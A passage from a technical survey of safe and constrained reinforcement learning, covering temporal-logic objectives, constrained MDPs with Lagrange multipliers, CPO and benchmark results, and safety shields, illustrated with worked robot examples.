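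If each visit to a charger ends the run in success with probability 0.01, a robot using the near charger succeeds 99 per cent of the time, because the run usually ends before the robot falls. The agent therefore picks the near charger. It would pick the far charger only if the ending probability were below about 0.0019. If the robot fell on only one lap in 100,000, that limit would be 0.00019. A designer who does not know the risk of falling cannot tell how small the ending probability must be. A similar method with two discount factors has the same weakness.

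Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, calls existing methods with optimality guarantees impractical, partly because it is unclear how to choose such settings and partly because they need so much data. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) gives improved theoretical results on choosing the settings. In its experiments, the program PRISM computes the probability that the learned policy satisfies the formula, which is a more direct check than the return.

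### Rewarding the long-run average

Discounting causes this problem, so one alternative is to maximize the average reward per step over an endless run. For "eventually charger", a reward machine can give 1 at every step after the first visit. The delay before that visit, however long, doesn't affect the long-run average, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the charger.

"Infinitely often" is harder to reward. If each visit to the charger earns a reward of 1, a robot that charges every second step averages 0.5 per step and one that charges every tenth step averages 0.1, although both satisfy the formula. A route that allows charging every second step but fails half the time would average 0.25 and beat a reliable route that allows charging only every tenth step. Alur and colleagues proved that no reward machine that reads only the labels can avoid this problem in every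 environment. They left open whether a machine designed for the particular states and actions could.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, showed that LTL objectives, and the broader class of ω-regular objectives, can be translated into average rewards. The machine that assigns the rewards needs memory, which they demonstrate with a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that has made its visit and a car that never makes one both drive along the same road for ever, so rewards that depend only on the current step give them the same average. A machine that counts the visits can give 1 per step after the first visit and 0 before it or after a second one.

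The cleaning robot can be rewarded for committing to a suitable routine. If the designer knows which moves are possible, though not how likely each outcome is, a program can find sets of product states in which the robot can remain forever while returning to the charger again and again. The program fixes one action for each state in such a set, so that following these actions brings the robot back to the charger infinitely often. The robot earns 1 per step as long as it follows them, so its average reward no longer depends on how often it charges. If it deviates, it earns nothing from then on. Giving 1 per step anywhere in the set, whatever the action, would let the robot circle in the corridor outside and never charge.

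If the designer does not know which transitions are possible, the machine also has to record every transition seen so far and update the routines when a new one appears. A robot that has deviated can earn rewards again after it discovers a new transition. Recording transitions makes the machine enormous. With ten product states and two actions, there are 200 conceivable transitions and so up to 2²⁰⁰ possible records. The construction also requires a finite number of states and actions, and an agent that can fully observe its state.

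In return, a policy whose average reward under this machine is within 0.01 of the best satisfies the formula with a probability within 0.01 of the best. This holds because the average reward never exceeds the probability of satisfying the formula, and the best average equals the best probability. Alur and colleagues proved that translations to discounted rewards cannot guarantee this in general, even for a formula that only requires that something never happens.

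Le and colleagues also give a learning method that solves a series of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k and a permitted error of 1/k in round k. Round k fails with probability at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the method returns is optimal.

### What finite data cannot settle

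The designer cannot tell from this guarantee when to stop training. Some algorithms for discounted rewards have a stronger guarantee, called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). The designer chooses an accuracy and a confidence level, and can then calculate a limit on how many bad policies the algorithm will produce. The limit depends on the number of states and actions but not on the transition probabilities.

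Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm can give such a guarantee for all safety formulas. Suppose the robot can patrol either of two corridors forever, and one of them has a loose floorboard with a one in 20,000 chance per step of dropping it into the stairwell. In an endless run, the robot is certain to fall if it stays in that corridor, but it is safe in the other. No single policy can be nearly optimal both in a building where the first corridor has the loose floorboard and in one where the second does.

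Suppose an algorithm is guaranteed, with 90 per cent confidence, to produce at most 1,000 bad policies. The floorboard has a 90 per cent chance of holding for the first 2,001 steps, even if the robot never leaves the bad corridor. If it does, the data are the same whichever corridor is bad. Of the 2,001 policies the algorithm has produced by then, more than 1,000 must be bad in one of the two buildings, so the guarantee cannot be true in both. A larger limit does not help, because the same argument applies with a smaller risk of the floorboard breaking.

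Concurrent work cited by Alur and colleagues found the same for every LTL formula that cannot be decided within a fixed number of steps. A designer who can add a deadline avoids the problem. "Stay out of the stairwell for the next 1,000 steps" is much easier to learn, since an agent using a corridor with a one in 20,000 risk of entering the stairwell at each step meets the requirement 95 per cent of the time.

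It also helps if the designer knows the smallest nonzero transition probability, because an algorithm can then work out how often it must try each action before it may treat a bad outcome as impossible. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) builds on this for tasks of the form "eventually reach the goal". Its algorithm works in stages, and in stage k it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. It then aims for a policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best, with a chance of failure of at most 1/2ᵏ.

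The early assumptions may be wrong. For a floorboard with a risk of one in 20,000, they are wrong until stage 15. After that, each stage has a valid guarantee. The permitted error also keeps shrinking. Because the algorithm considers only finitely many policies, there is a gap between the best policy and the next best, and the permitted error eventually falls below it. From then on, any near-optimal policy is optimal. With probability 1, the algorithm therefore produces only optimal policies after some finite stage.

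This does not conflict with the impossibility result, because that stage depends on the smallest probability and the gap, and the designer knows neither. Palasamudram and colleagues give a general but tiny lower bound on the gap. For five states, two actions and probabilities that are multiples of 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻²⁹, and the permitted error does not get that small until stage 97.

Le and colleagues had already proved that every policy from some round on is optimal. The new paper credits them only with proving that the policies get arbitrarily close to optimal, and presents its own guarantee as stronger. The paper's advances are that it relates that round to properties of the system and provides a program to test. The result also matters beyond reachability, since satisfying any LTL formula reduces to reaching a set of product states from which the agent can satisfy it with probability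 1.

On nine standard test problems, with ten trials each, the program usually found an optimal policy by stage 2, though one of the nine is uninformative because no policy can reach its goal. Confirming that the policy was optimal took much longer. In one problem the policies were optimal from stage 2, but the program's upper and lower bounds on the probability of success only began to converge around stage 16. The program also departs from the theoretical algorithm in some ways to save time.

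### A formula as a hard constraint

So far the formula has described the whole task, but often it is a condition the robot must meet while pursuing another goal, such as cleaning floors. In *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024) look for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those that satisfy the formula with probability 1.

There may be no such policy. Suppose the robot receives a reward of 1 for each step of cleaning and nothing for a step at the charger, and it must visit the charger at least once. Whenever it visits, waiting one more step would earn slightly more. Never visiting would earn the most, but it breaks the requirement.

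Zeitler and colleagues prove that the agent can still get as close to the best reward as desired. It follows the most rewarding policy for a fixed number of steps, then switches to one that satisfies the formula. Before switching, it must avoid any state from which it could no longer be certain of satisfying the formula. Discounting, which caused the trouble earlier, helps here because it limits how much reward the agent can lose by switching late. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, all rewards after step 66 are together worth less than 0.01.

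During training, the method turns the formula into a penalty of r_max/((1 − γ)γᵀ), where r_max is the largest reward per step, γ is the discount factor and T is the length of the longest run. The agent incurs this penalty if it violates the safety part of the formula, or if it has not met the rest by the end of the run. If r_max is 1, γ is 0.99 and T is 100 steps, the penalty is about 273.

In their experiments, a simulated aircraft followed a leader and could switch between a safe controller and an experimental one. It earned a reward of 1 for each step it used the experimental controller. The first task was to reach a region near the leader without getting too close, and the second added obstacles. In the third, two aircraft had to keep visiting the same region without colliding. Simulated runs have to end, so each time both aircraft had visited the region, the researchers ended the run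 in success with some probability, much like the "success" state above.

The table shows how often the best policy from each method satisfied the whole requirement. The figures in brackets are the share of steps spent on the experimental controller. SAC is another common learning algorithm, and CPO is designed for limits on expected cost.

| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
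|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, penalty for safety only | 2% (78%) | 20% (94%) | 0% (99%) |
| PPO, penalty for the whole formula | 100% (53%) | 100% (89%) | 100% (59%) |
| SAC, penalty for the whole formula | 100% (49%) | 100% (93%) | 0% (100%) |
| CPO, violation as a cost | 100% (41%) | 0% (24%) | 12% (23%) |

Only PPO with the full penalty met the requirement in all three tasks. CPO was at a disadvantage because it trained for about two million steps, while the others trained for about eight million. The results also come from each method's best policy, which the researchers chose by reward for the safety-only penalty and by success rate for the others. Even an unselected policy that succeeded in all 100 test runs could have a true failure rate of 3 per cent, which is well short of satisfying a formula with probability 1.

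### Formulas the agent has not seen

All of these methods train an agent for one formula, so a new requirement means new training. Some researchers instead train a single agent on many formulas and give it the current one as an input. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five methods of this kind on grids, simulated robots that move between coloured zones, and a robot arm.

The table gives their results for the coloured zones. "Familiar" formulas resemble those used in training, while "new" ones have structures that were absent from it. The last column covers endless tasks such as "visit blue and green infinitely often and never enter yellow or magenta", which has the same form as the charger formula.

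| Method | Success, familiar | Success, new | Violations, new | Violations, endless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 58% | 4% | 40% | not tested |
| GCRL-LTL | 85% | 63% | 11% | 46% |
| RAD-embeddings | 92% | 69% | 15% | not tested |
| DeepLTL | 84% | 71% | 13% | 34% |
| GenZ-LTL | 98% | 96% | 1% | 4% |

LTL2Action, which encodes the whole remaining formula with a neural network, almost never succeeded on new formulas. GenZ-LTL, which Guo co-authored, did best by a wide margin. It shows the agent only the current subgoal, so a new formula mostly consists of familiar pieces, and it treats the zones to avoid as hard constraints. Two of the other methods use a threshold to decide when an action is too risky, and Guo and colleagues note that the right threshold may differ between formulas.

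None of the five methods guarantees that an agent will satisfy a new formula. The tests of endless tasks also had to stop, so a violation rate of 4 per cent applies only to runs as long as the tests. If the risk stays the same as the run continues, the agent will eventually enter a forbidden zone, so the probability that it satisfies the formula is 0.

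## Setting limits on expected cost

Suppose the designer of the two-route robot accepts one fall in 20 runs. No penalty for falling reliably produces a policy with that level of risk, so the designer has to state the limit separately from the reward. The usual model for this is the constrained MDP (CMDP), which can limit several costs at once. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write the problem as

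maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, J_C(π) is its expected discounted cost, and d is the limit.

Suppose a fall has a cost of 1. Falls happen on the second move, so the short route has an expected cost of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the safe route has an expected cost of 0. A limit of one fall in 20 runs corresponds to an expected cost of 0.045. The short route alone exceeds this limit and the safe route alone earns only 0.729, so the best policy chooses between them at random, taking each half the time and earning 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.729 = 0.7695. An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP often does not.

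### A linear programme over visits

For a system with finitely many states and known transition probabilities, a linear program can find the best policy. Its unknowns are expected visit counts instead of action probabilities. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of r(s, a)·x(s, a) over all states and actions, and the cost is the sum of c(s, a)·x(s, a), where r(s, a) and c(s, a) are the average reward and cost of taking action a in state s.

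The visits have to be consistent with the dynamics, since the agent can act in a state only as often as it gets there. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)·x(s′, a′),

where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′ that might lead to s. The objective, the cost limit and these conditions are all linear. From the solution, the designer recovers a policy by choosing each action in proportion to its visits in that state.

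For the robot, let p be the expected number of times it chooses the short route at the fork, so that 1 − p is the expected number for the safe route. The program then reduces to maximising 0.81p + 0.729(1 − p) subject to 0.09p ≤ 0.045, which gives p = 0.5.

Working with action probabilities would be harder than working with visits, because return and cost are linear functions of the visits, and any average of two achievable sets of visits is also achievable. Suppose an agent earns 1 if it presses a button on two successive steps. If it presses with probability p each time, it earns p² on average, so the policy halfway between never pressing and always pressing earns 0.25. Averaging the visits of the never-pressing and always-pressing policies instead gives a policy that presses the first time with probability 0.5 and always presses again after a first press, which earns 0.5.

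### Putting a price on the cost

Most systems have too many states for the linear program, or unknown dynamics. The usual alternative is to turn the limit into a price. With a Lagrange multiplier λ of at least 0, the agent maximises

J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every unit of cost reduces the reward by λ. The multiplier is therefore a penalty, but the program adjusts it during training:

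λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy is below it.

Achieving zero violation with such a method usually requires a safety margin. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) applies multipliers to the linear program and tightens each limit slightly, so that errors break the original limit only if they exceed the margin.

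For the robot, the weighted objective is 0.81 − 0.045λ on the short route and 0.729 + 0.045λ on the safe one. The dual value at λ is the larger of the two. It is never below the best return within the limit, because the bracketed term is zero or less for any policy that meets the limit, so the weighting cannot reduce that policy's objective below its return. The dual value is lowest at λ = 0.9, where both routes give 0.7695. This equals the best return within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

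Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that this holds for constrained problems in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and some policy meets every limit with a margin (Slater's condition). Their proof averages the visits of different policies. If one policy is best for a strict limit and another for a loose one, averaging their visits gives a policy that meets the limit halfway between, with a return halfway between theirs. The best return, plotted against the limit, therefore never curves upwards, which is enough to make the duality gap zero.

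The robot's best return is 0.729 + 0.9d for limits d up to 0.09, and 0.81 for looser limits. The slope of 0.9 is the multiplier, also called the shadow price because it measures how much the best return increases per unit of additional permitted cost.

The result nearly holds for neural networks that can approximate any policy. But small errors in the action probabilities affect every later state, and Paternain and colleagues' bound on the resulting error in visit frequencies grows with 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

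### The right price with the wrong policy

At λ = 0.9, both routes and every mixture of them score equally, as they did when 0.9 was a fixed penalty for falling. The multiplier method therefore finds the correct value of the problem, but no choice of λ makes the correct policy the only optimal one.

Adjusting the multiplier during training does not help. With a step size of 8, it starts at 0 and rises by 0.36 in each round in which the robot takes the short route. After three rounds it reaches 1.08 and the robot switches to the safe route. The multiplier then drops to 0.72, the robot switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Over many rounds the average cost is 0.045 and the average return is 0.7695, as they should be, but whenever the designer stops training, the final policy takes only one of the two routes.

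Even when the gap is zero, fixed multipliers can fail to single out the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a middle area between them. From either region it can stay or move to the middle, but it cannot stay in the middle. The best policy chooses at random between the two available moves and spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose time in the middle earns a reward of 1 and time in each region earns that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the middle at every opportunity and spends at most half its time in the two regions, which require two-thirds. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the agent stays in that region forever. If both equal 1,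 all policies tie.

There is no contradiction, because zero duality gap concerns optimal values. It implies that the best constrained policy maximises the weighted reward when cost has the right weight, but other policies may maximise it too. If the best constrained policy has to be random, there must be a tie, because the weighted problem also has a deterministic optimal policy.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues fix the method by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent learns how to act at every value of the multipliers. After training, the program keeps updating them from the costs it observes, and the agent responds. The multiplier therefore records how far the agent is over or under its limit. If the robot falls while λ is 0, a step size of 8 raises λ to 8 × (0.9 − 0.045) = 6.84. The robot then takes the safe route for 17 runs before λ is low enough for it to take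 the short one.

They prove that with these updates the long-run average of each cost meets its limit with probability 1. The average reward is within ηB²/2 of the best, where B bounds how far a single step can be from its target. This assumes that the agent has learned the best response to every price, that the observed costs are unbiased estimates, and that some policy meets the limits with a margin. In a test with four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

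The designer has to keep updating the multiplier after training, which is unusual. An alternative is to save the policies from many rounds and draw one at random for each run, but storing thousands of neural networks is rarely practical. Leaving an ordinary multiplier method running also works on average, but it reacts slowly because the agent has to relearn its behaviour whenever the multiplier changes. In the three-place example, the ordinary method took about 8,000 rounds to switch behaviour after the multiplier had passed 1.

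### What constrained policy optimisation guarantees

With an ordinary multiplier method, the policy may exceed the cost limit for much of training. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, is designed to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. It computes a new multiplier from scratch for each update. CPO uses recent runs to predict how a small change in the policy would affect return and cost. It then picks the change that raises the return most while keeping the predicted cost within the limit and the average divergence from the old policy at or below δ.

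The prediction is only accurate near the old policy, so the cost may still exceed the limit. If the program solves each update exactly, then

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then following the old one.

This guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it allows the expected cost to exceed the limit by up to 140, but if a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a run cannot be more than 100 anyway. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that never exceeds the limit in theory, but its steps would be very small when the discount factor is close to 1.

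The program the researchers ran departs further from the theorem because it uses linear approximations of return and cost, estimated from samples. If a proposed change to the policy breaks the estimated limit, the program shortens the change. If no permitted change meets the limit, the program takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. To compensate for the errors, the researchers usually added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent was about to enter an unsafe state.

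In tests of Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), simulated robots had to run in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe area, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit, while a multiplier method usually met the limit by the end of training but not throughout. Fixed penalties were hard to set. For a four-legged robot, a penalty weight of 1 led to very high costs, but with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

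### Results on current benchmarks

CPO does not always stay within the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) compared 12 methods on nine simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, with five training runs for each. The limit on average cost was 25 per episode. The table shows the return, with the cost in brackets, for three of the methods on the four navigation tasks. PPO-Lagrangian is PPO with an ordinary multiplier.

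| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) |
| Car, goal | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 26.7 (27.4) |
| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 7.0 (25.0) |
| Point, goal | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 22.6 (26.9) |

CSPO, the researchers' own method, had the highest return on these four tasks among methods that met the limit. It adds a correction to the multiplier whenever the policy exceeds the limit, so the agent does not have to wait for the multiplier to rise. The correction is smaller where a slight change in the policy has a large effect on cost, which reduces overshooting. On a running task with a two-legged cheetah, however, an older method, FOCOPS, had a return of 2,871 within the limit, while CSPO had 2,008.

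According to the theory behind CSPO, training approaches a point where small changes no longer help. That point may not be the best policy, and the theory does not bound costs during training.

### Runs that exceed the budget

The figures in the table are averages over runs. An average cost of 24 can include many runs with a cost of 50, just as the electric car described earlier could meet its average limit and still run out of charge on half its trips. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured how often this happens. They trained agents on the car-and-goal task with a budget of 25 and ran each of five trained agents 1,000 times.

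| What the limit applies to | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average cost of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, ordinary state | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, accumulated cost in the state | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36% | 46.0 |
| Average excess over the budget | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% | 31.4 |
| Average excess, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

All four agents meet a limit of 25 on average cost, but the first two exceeded 25 by a wide margin in about a third of their runs.

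The last two agents have a utility constraint, which limits the average of some function of a run's total cost. The function here is max(C − b, 0), where C is the total cost and b is the budget, so a run under budget cannot make up for one over it. For the electric car, the average excess is 15 per cent of the battery, so a limit near zero rules that policy out.

The best action may depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used, so the researchers add the accumulated cost to the state. For all agents except those in the first and last rows, they also draw a new budget at random for each training run, which lets the operator choose the budget after training. On all 16 navigation tasks they tried, their method earned more reward than the earlier methods they compared it with, which did not include CSPO.

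An average excess of zero would mean that no run goes over budget. The trained agent still exceeded the budget in 9 per cent of runs, partly because its cost estimates are imperfect. The program also allows a small tolerance, since no policy can keep its average excess strictly below a limit of zero. Moghimi and Ávila Pires say that their method still lacks theoretical analysis.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method for which there is a theorem. The method also adds the accumulated cost to the state, and it subtracts λ times the total cost from the return of every run that exceeds its budget b. Let G be the difference in expected return, before penalties, between the best unconstrained policy and the best policy that never exceeds the budget. The optimal policy under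 the penalty has an expected penalty of at most G, since otherwise never exceeding the budget would be better. Each run over budget is penalised by at least λb, so the probability of such a run is at most G/(λb). Setting λ to G/(αb) makes this probability at most α, for any chosen α.

For the robot, G is 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081. If the budget is 0.5, so that any fall exceeds it, and α is 0.05, then λ has to be 3.24. With this λ, the value of the short route drops to 0.81 − 0.324 = 0.486, so the robot always takes the safe route. The policy meets the requirement but is more cautious than the designer asked for.

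### Costs during training

A limit on the final policy's expected cost does not restrict what the agent does while it learns. The total cost of training is the sum of the costs of all the intermediate policies. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) treat reducing this sum as a separate goal. They also want to avoid intermediate policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a run with a very high cost.

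Before each update, their method shifts the policy slightly in the direction that would make it worse, and computes the update from there. For a simple bell-shaped policy and the shift used in the paper's illustration, a rare action three standard deviations from the mean gets about 30 per cent more weight if it turned out badly and 24 per cent less if it turned out well. The researchers added the method to CPO and three other algorithms and tested them on up to four tasks. Safety, return or both improved in each case, but the method does not bound the cost of training.

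*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) proves that, in systems with finitely many states, the total excess cost and the total reward lost over T steps both grow no faster than roughly √T, with high probability. Training for four times as long therefore roughly doubles the bound on total excess cost and halves the bound on the average per step. However, steps below the cost limit can offset later steps above it, so the agent may still exceed the limit for long stretches.

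A changing multiplier would make this hard to prove, since each change alters the reward and therefore all the values the agent has learned. Yu and colleagues keep the reward fixed and put the accumulated excess into the state. They then add the difference of a potential, as in reward shaping, but leave the potential above zero at the end of the run if the agent is over its limit. This would be a mistake in ordinary shaping, but here it penalises the agent for the excess. The designer has to know in advance how much slack the limit leaves. The algorithm is efficient only in the theoretical sense, since it needs on the order of 10¹⁷ operations for ten states, two actions and a million steps.

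### Heating and cooling a building

*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, November 2026) compared a fixed penalty, a multiplier and a restriction on actions in a simulator of office buildings. The controller had to keep every room within a comfortable temperature range at low cost. The score was a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2), so lower was better.

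The researchers began with a planner that predicts the next temperature from a simple heat model and chooses the lowest-cost settings. One version had to keep the predicted temperature in range, while another could leave the range but incurred a penalty. The two behaved alike when the penalty weight exceeded the shadow price, which here is the saving in energy and carbon from allowing one more unit of discomfort. The researchers estimated the shadow price at 0.15 in the units of the score, about a quarter of the 0.6 weight that the score gives to comfort. If that weight had been below 0.15, giving up some comfort to save energy would have been the better choice, and the penalty version would have scored better.

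The shadow price differs between buildings. On 48 new buildings, the best weight from training gave a score 3.9 per cent worse than the strict version. A smaller weight, which had been only 7.5 per cent worse in training, made the score almost five times as high. The robot's shadow price also varies with the risk of falling, so a designer can keep the same limit but must change the penalty. With a limit of 0.045, the shadow price is 0.9 if the risk is 0.1 and 0.27 if it is 0.15. If the risk is 0.02, the shadow price is 0 because the short route already meets the limit.

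The researchers then trained neural networks with PPO. One version used the score as the reward, with its fixed weight on comfort. Another raised the weight with a multiplier while discomfort was above a threshold. A third used projection, replacing each action with the nearest one that the heat model predicted would keep the room in range. The table shows the loss per step in thousandths, with the part due to discomfort in brackets.

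| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

Projection kept the rooms comfortable from the start because the heat model supplied what the other agents had to learn. After about a million steps, the multiplier method achieved a lower total loss than projection, but discomfort under it stayed several times higher and rose again towards the end.

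The fixed penalty never worked well, although its weight was about four times the shadow price. The best policy under this penalty meets the comfort requirement, so the problem must be in learning. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak, since all rooms shared one reward, which a single cold room hardly changed. The multiplier reached 61 in one run and 50 in the other, which amplified the signal.

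They could not explain why the projected agent's energy use and emissions got worse after 1.3 million steps. One possibility is that PPO credits the action the network chose, while the building received a different one. The evidence is thin, with three training runs per method up to 400,000 steps and two separate, longer runs after that.

On the challenge's public leaderboard, the planner with the strict requirement scored 0.0119. After 1.2 million steps, the learned policies scored 0.0354 with the multiplier, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0585 with the fixed penalty. If a designer's model is good enough for projection, planning directly with that model may therefore work better.

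## Blocking unsafe actions with a model of the system

Projection in the office buildings relied on a model of how rooms heat up, but many designers know much less about their systems. The designer of a hot water tank may know how fast water can flow in and out, but not how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. Knowing the flow limits is enough for a shield to prevent the tank from overflowing, while a learning algorithm finds out how to save energy.

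Because a shield checks every action before it takes effect, its guarantee covers training as well as deployment, whichever algorithm proposes the actions.

### From a safety formula to a set of allowed actions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to compute a shield for such a tank. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

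The designer writes these requirements as a safety formula in LTL, and a program translates it into an automaton that tracks how long ago the valve moved. The designer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that describes every way the water level might change in the next second. The abstraction needs no probabilities, and it may include changes that never happen, but it must include every change that can happen.

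The program combines the two automata into a game with 602 states. In each round, the environment picks any water level that the abstraction permits, and the controller picks a valve setting. The controller loses if it breaks the formula. To solve the game, the program starts with all the states that do not break the formula and removes those in which the environment has a move after which no valve setting keeps the game within the set. It repeats this until nothing changes. The controller can always avoid losing from the remaining states, so they are the viability kernel for a worst-case environment. The shield allows an action if every state it might lead to is in this set.

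The shield enforces two limits that are not written in the formula. It blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because opening commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which may add 6 litres. It also keeps an open valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because closing it may lower the level by 3 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks no more than it has to. For any blocked action, there is some system consistent with the abstraction in which the action could lead to a violation that the agent can no longer rule out. (The guarantee lapses if the real tank does something that the abstraction excludes, such as springing a leak.)

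Computing the shields took at most two seconds for the tank, two grid worlds and a simulated car. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. On the tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but sooner with one.

### Filtering before the choice or replacing after it

A shield can remove the unsafe actions before the agent chooses, which is called action masking. The learning algorithm must then accept a list of actions that changes from step to step. The shield can instead let the agent choose and then replace an unsafe choice with a safe one. This second method works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that has finished training.

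When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the original action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalizing it or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. A penalty discourages the unsafe action but does not rule it out, and the replacement's reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Either way, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

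The choice also affects learning. In one of the grid worlds, the only version of the shielded agent to find the best path ranked three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one without penalizing the agent for the others. Agents that proposed a single action or received penalties settled on worse paths.

We can treat the shield as part of the environment, which gives a new MDP whose states each combine a state of the system with a state of the shield. In this MDP, masking leaves fewer actions, and replacement gives an unsafe action the effects of its substitute. Any algorithm that converges to an optimal policy on ordinary MDPs therefore converges to the best allowed policy here, provided the agent can observe the shield's state, such as the time since the valve last moved. The rule for choosing substitutes must also stay fixed, although it may be random.

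### Why no shield for probabilistic safety is perfect

Sometimes every action carries a small risk, so a shield that rules out all risk would block every action. The designer may then require only that the probability of failure stay small. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield for such a requirement cannot have both properties of the tank's shield.

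Suppose a robot enters a building by the east or the west door with equal probability. Behind each door are a safe lift and a staircase on which the robot always falls. The designer accepts a fall in half of runs. A robot that takes the stairs behind only one door meets this requirement, but one that takes them behind both falls every time.

Suppose the robot has entered by the east door and chooses the stairs. Whether this is acceptable depends on what it would have done behind the west door, which the shield cannot observe in this run. If the shield allows the stairs behind both doors, it allows a robot that always falls. If it blocks them behind the east door, it interferes with the safe policy of taking the stairs only there. The same is true of the west door. Therefore, no shield can guarantee the threshold without interfering with at least one safe policy.

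Heck and colleagues construct such an example, with five states, for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. At a threshold of 0 the conflict disappears, because a single risky choice then makes a policy unsafe, whatever it does elsewhere.

### Checking each action separately

A common rule avoids the problem by checking each action on its own. It calculates the risk of failure if the agent takes the action and acts as safely as possible afterwards, and allows the action if this risk is below the threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, use this rule in TempestPy, a Python library for building shields.

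However, the agent does not have to act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a robot comes to ten icy bridges in a row, each with a safe detour. If it tries to cross a bridge, it falls off with probability 0.04. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule allows the robot to cross every bridge, because each time it could take the detours from then on. A robot that tries to cross all ten has a 1 − 0.96¹⁰ probability of falling, or about one in three. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same weakness in its own shields, which ignore the risk that the agent has already taken.

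Another version of the rule allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed multiple of the safest action's risk. If the safest action has no risk, this version blocks every action that has any. Heck and colleagues prove that this version can allow an action after which the policy is bound to exceed the threshold, and that it can block actions even where no policy is unsafe.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

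Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep track of the whole run. The optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It adds up the extra risk of each choice, weighted by the probability of getting that far, and permits only the safest actions if a choice would push the total over the budget. Taking the stairs behind the east door adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is just within the budget. The same is true behind the west door, so a robot can still fall every time. The optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it does not guarantee that the overall risk stays within the budget.

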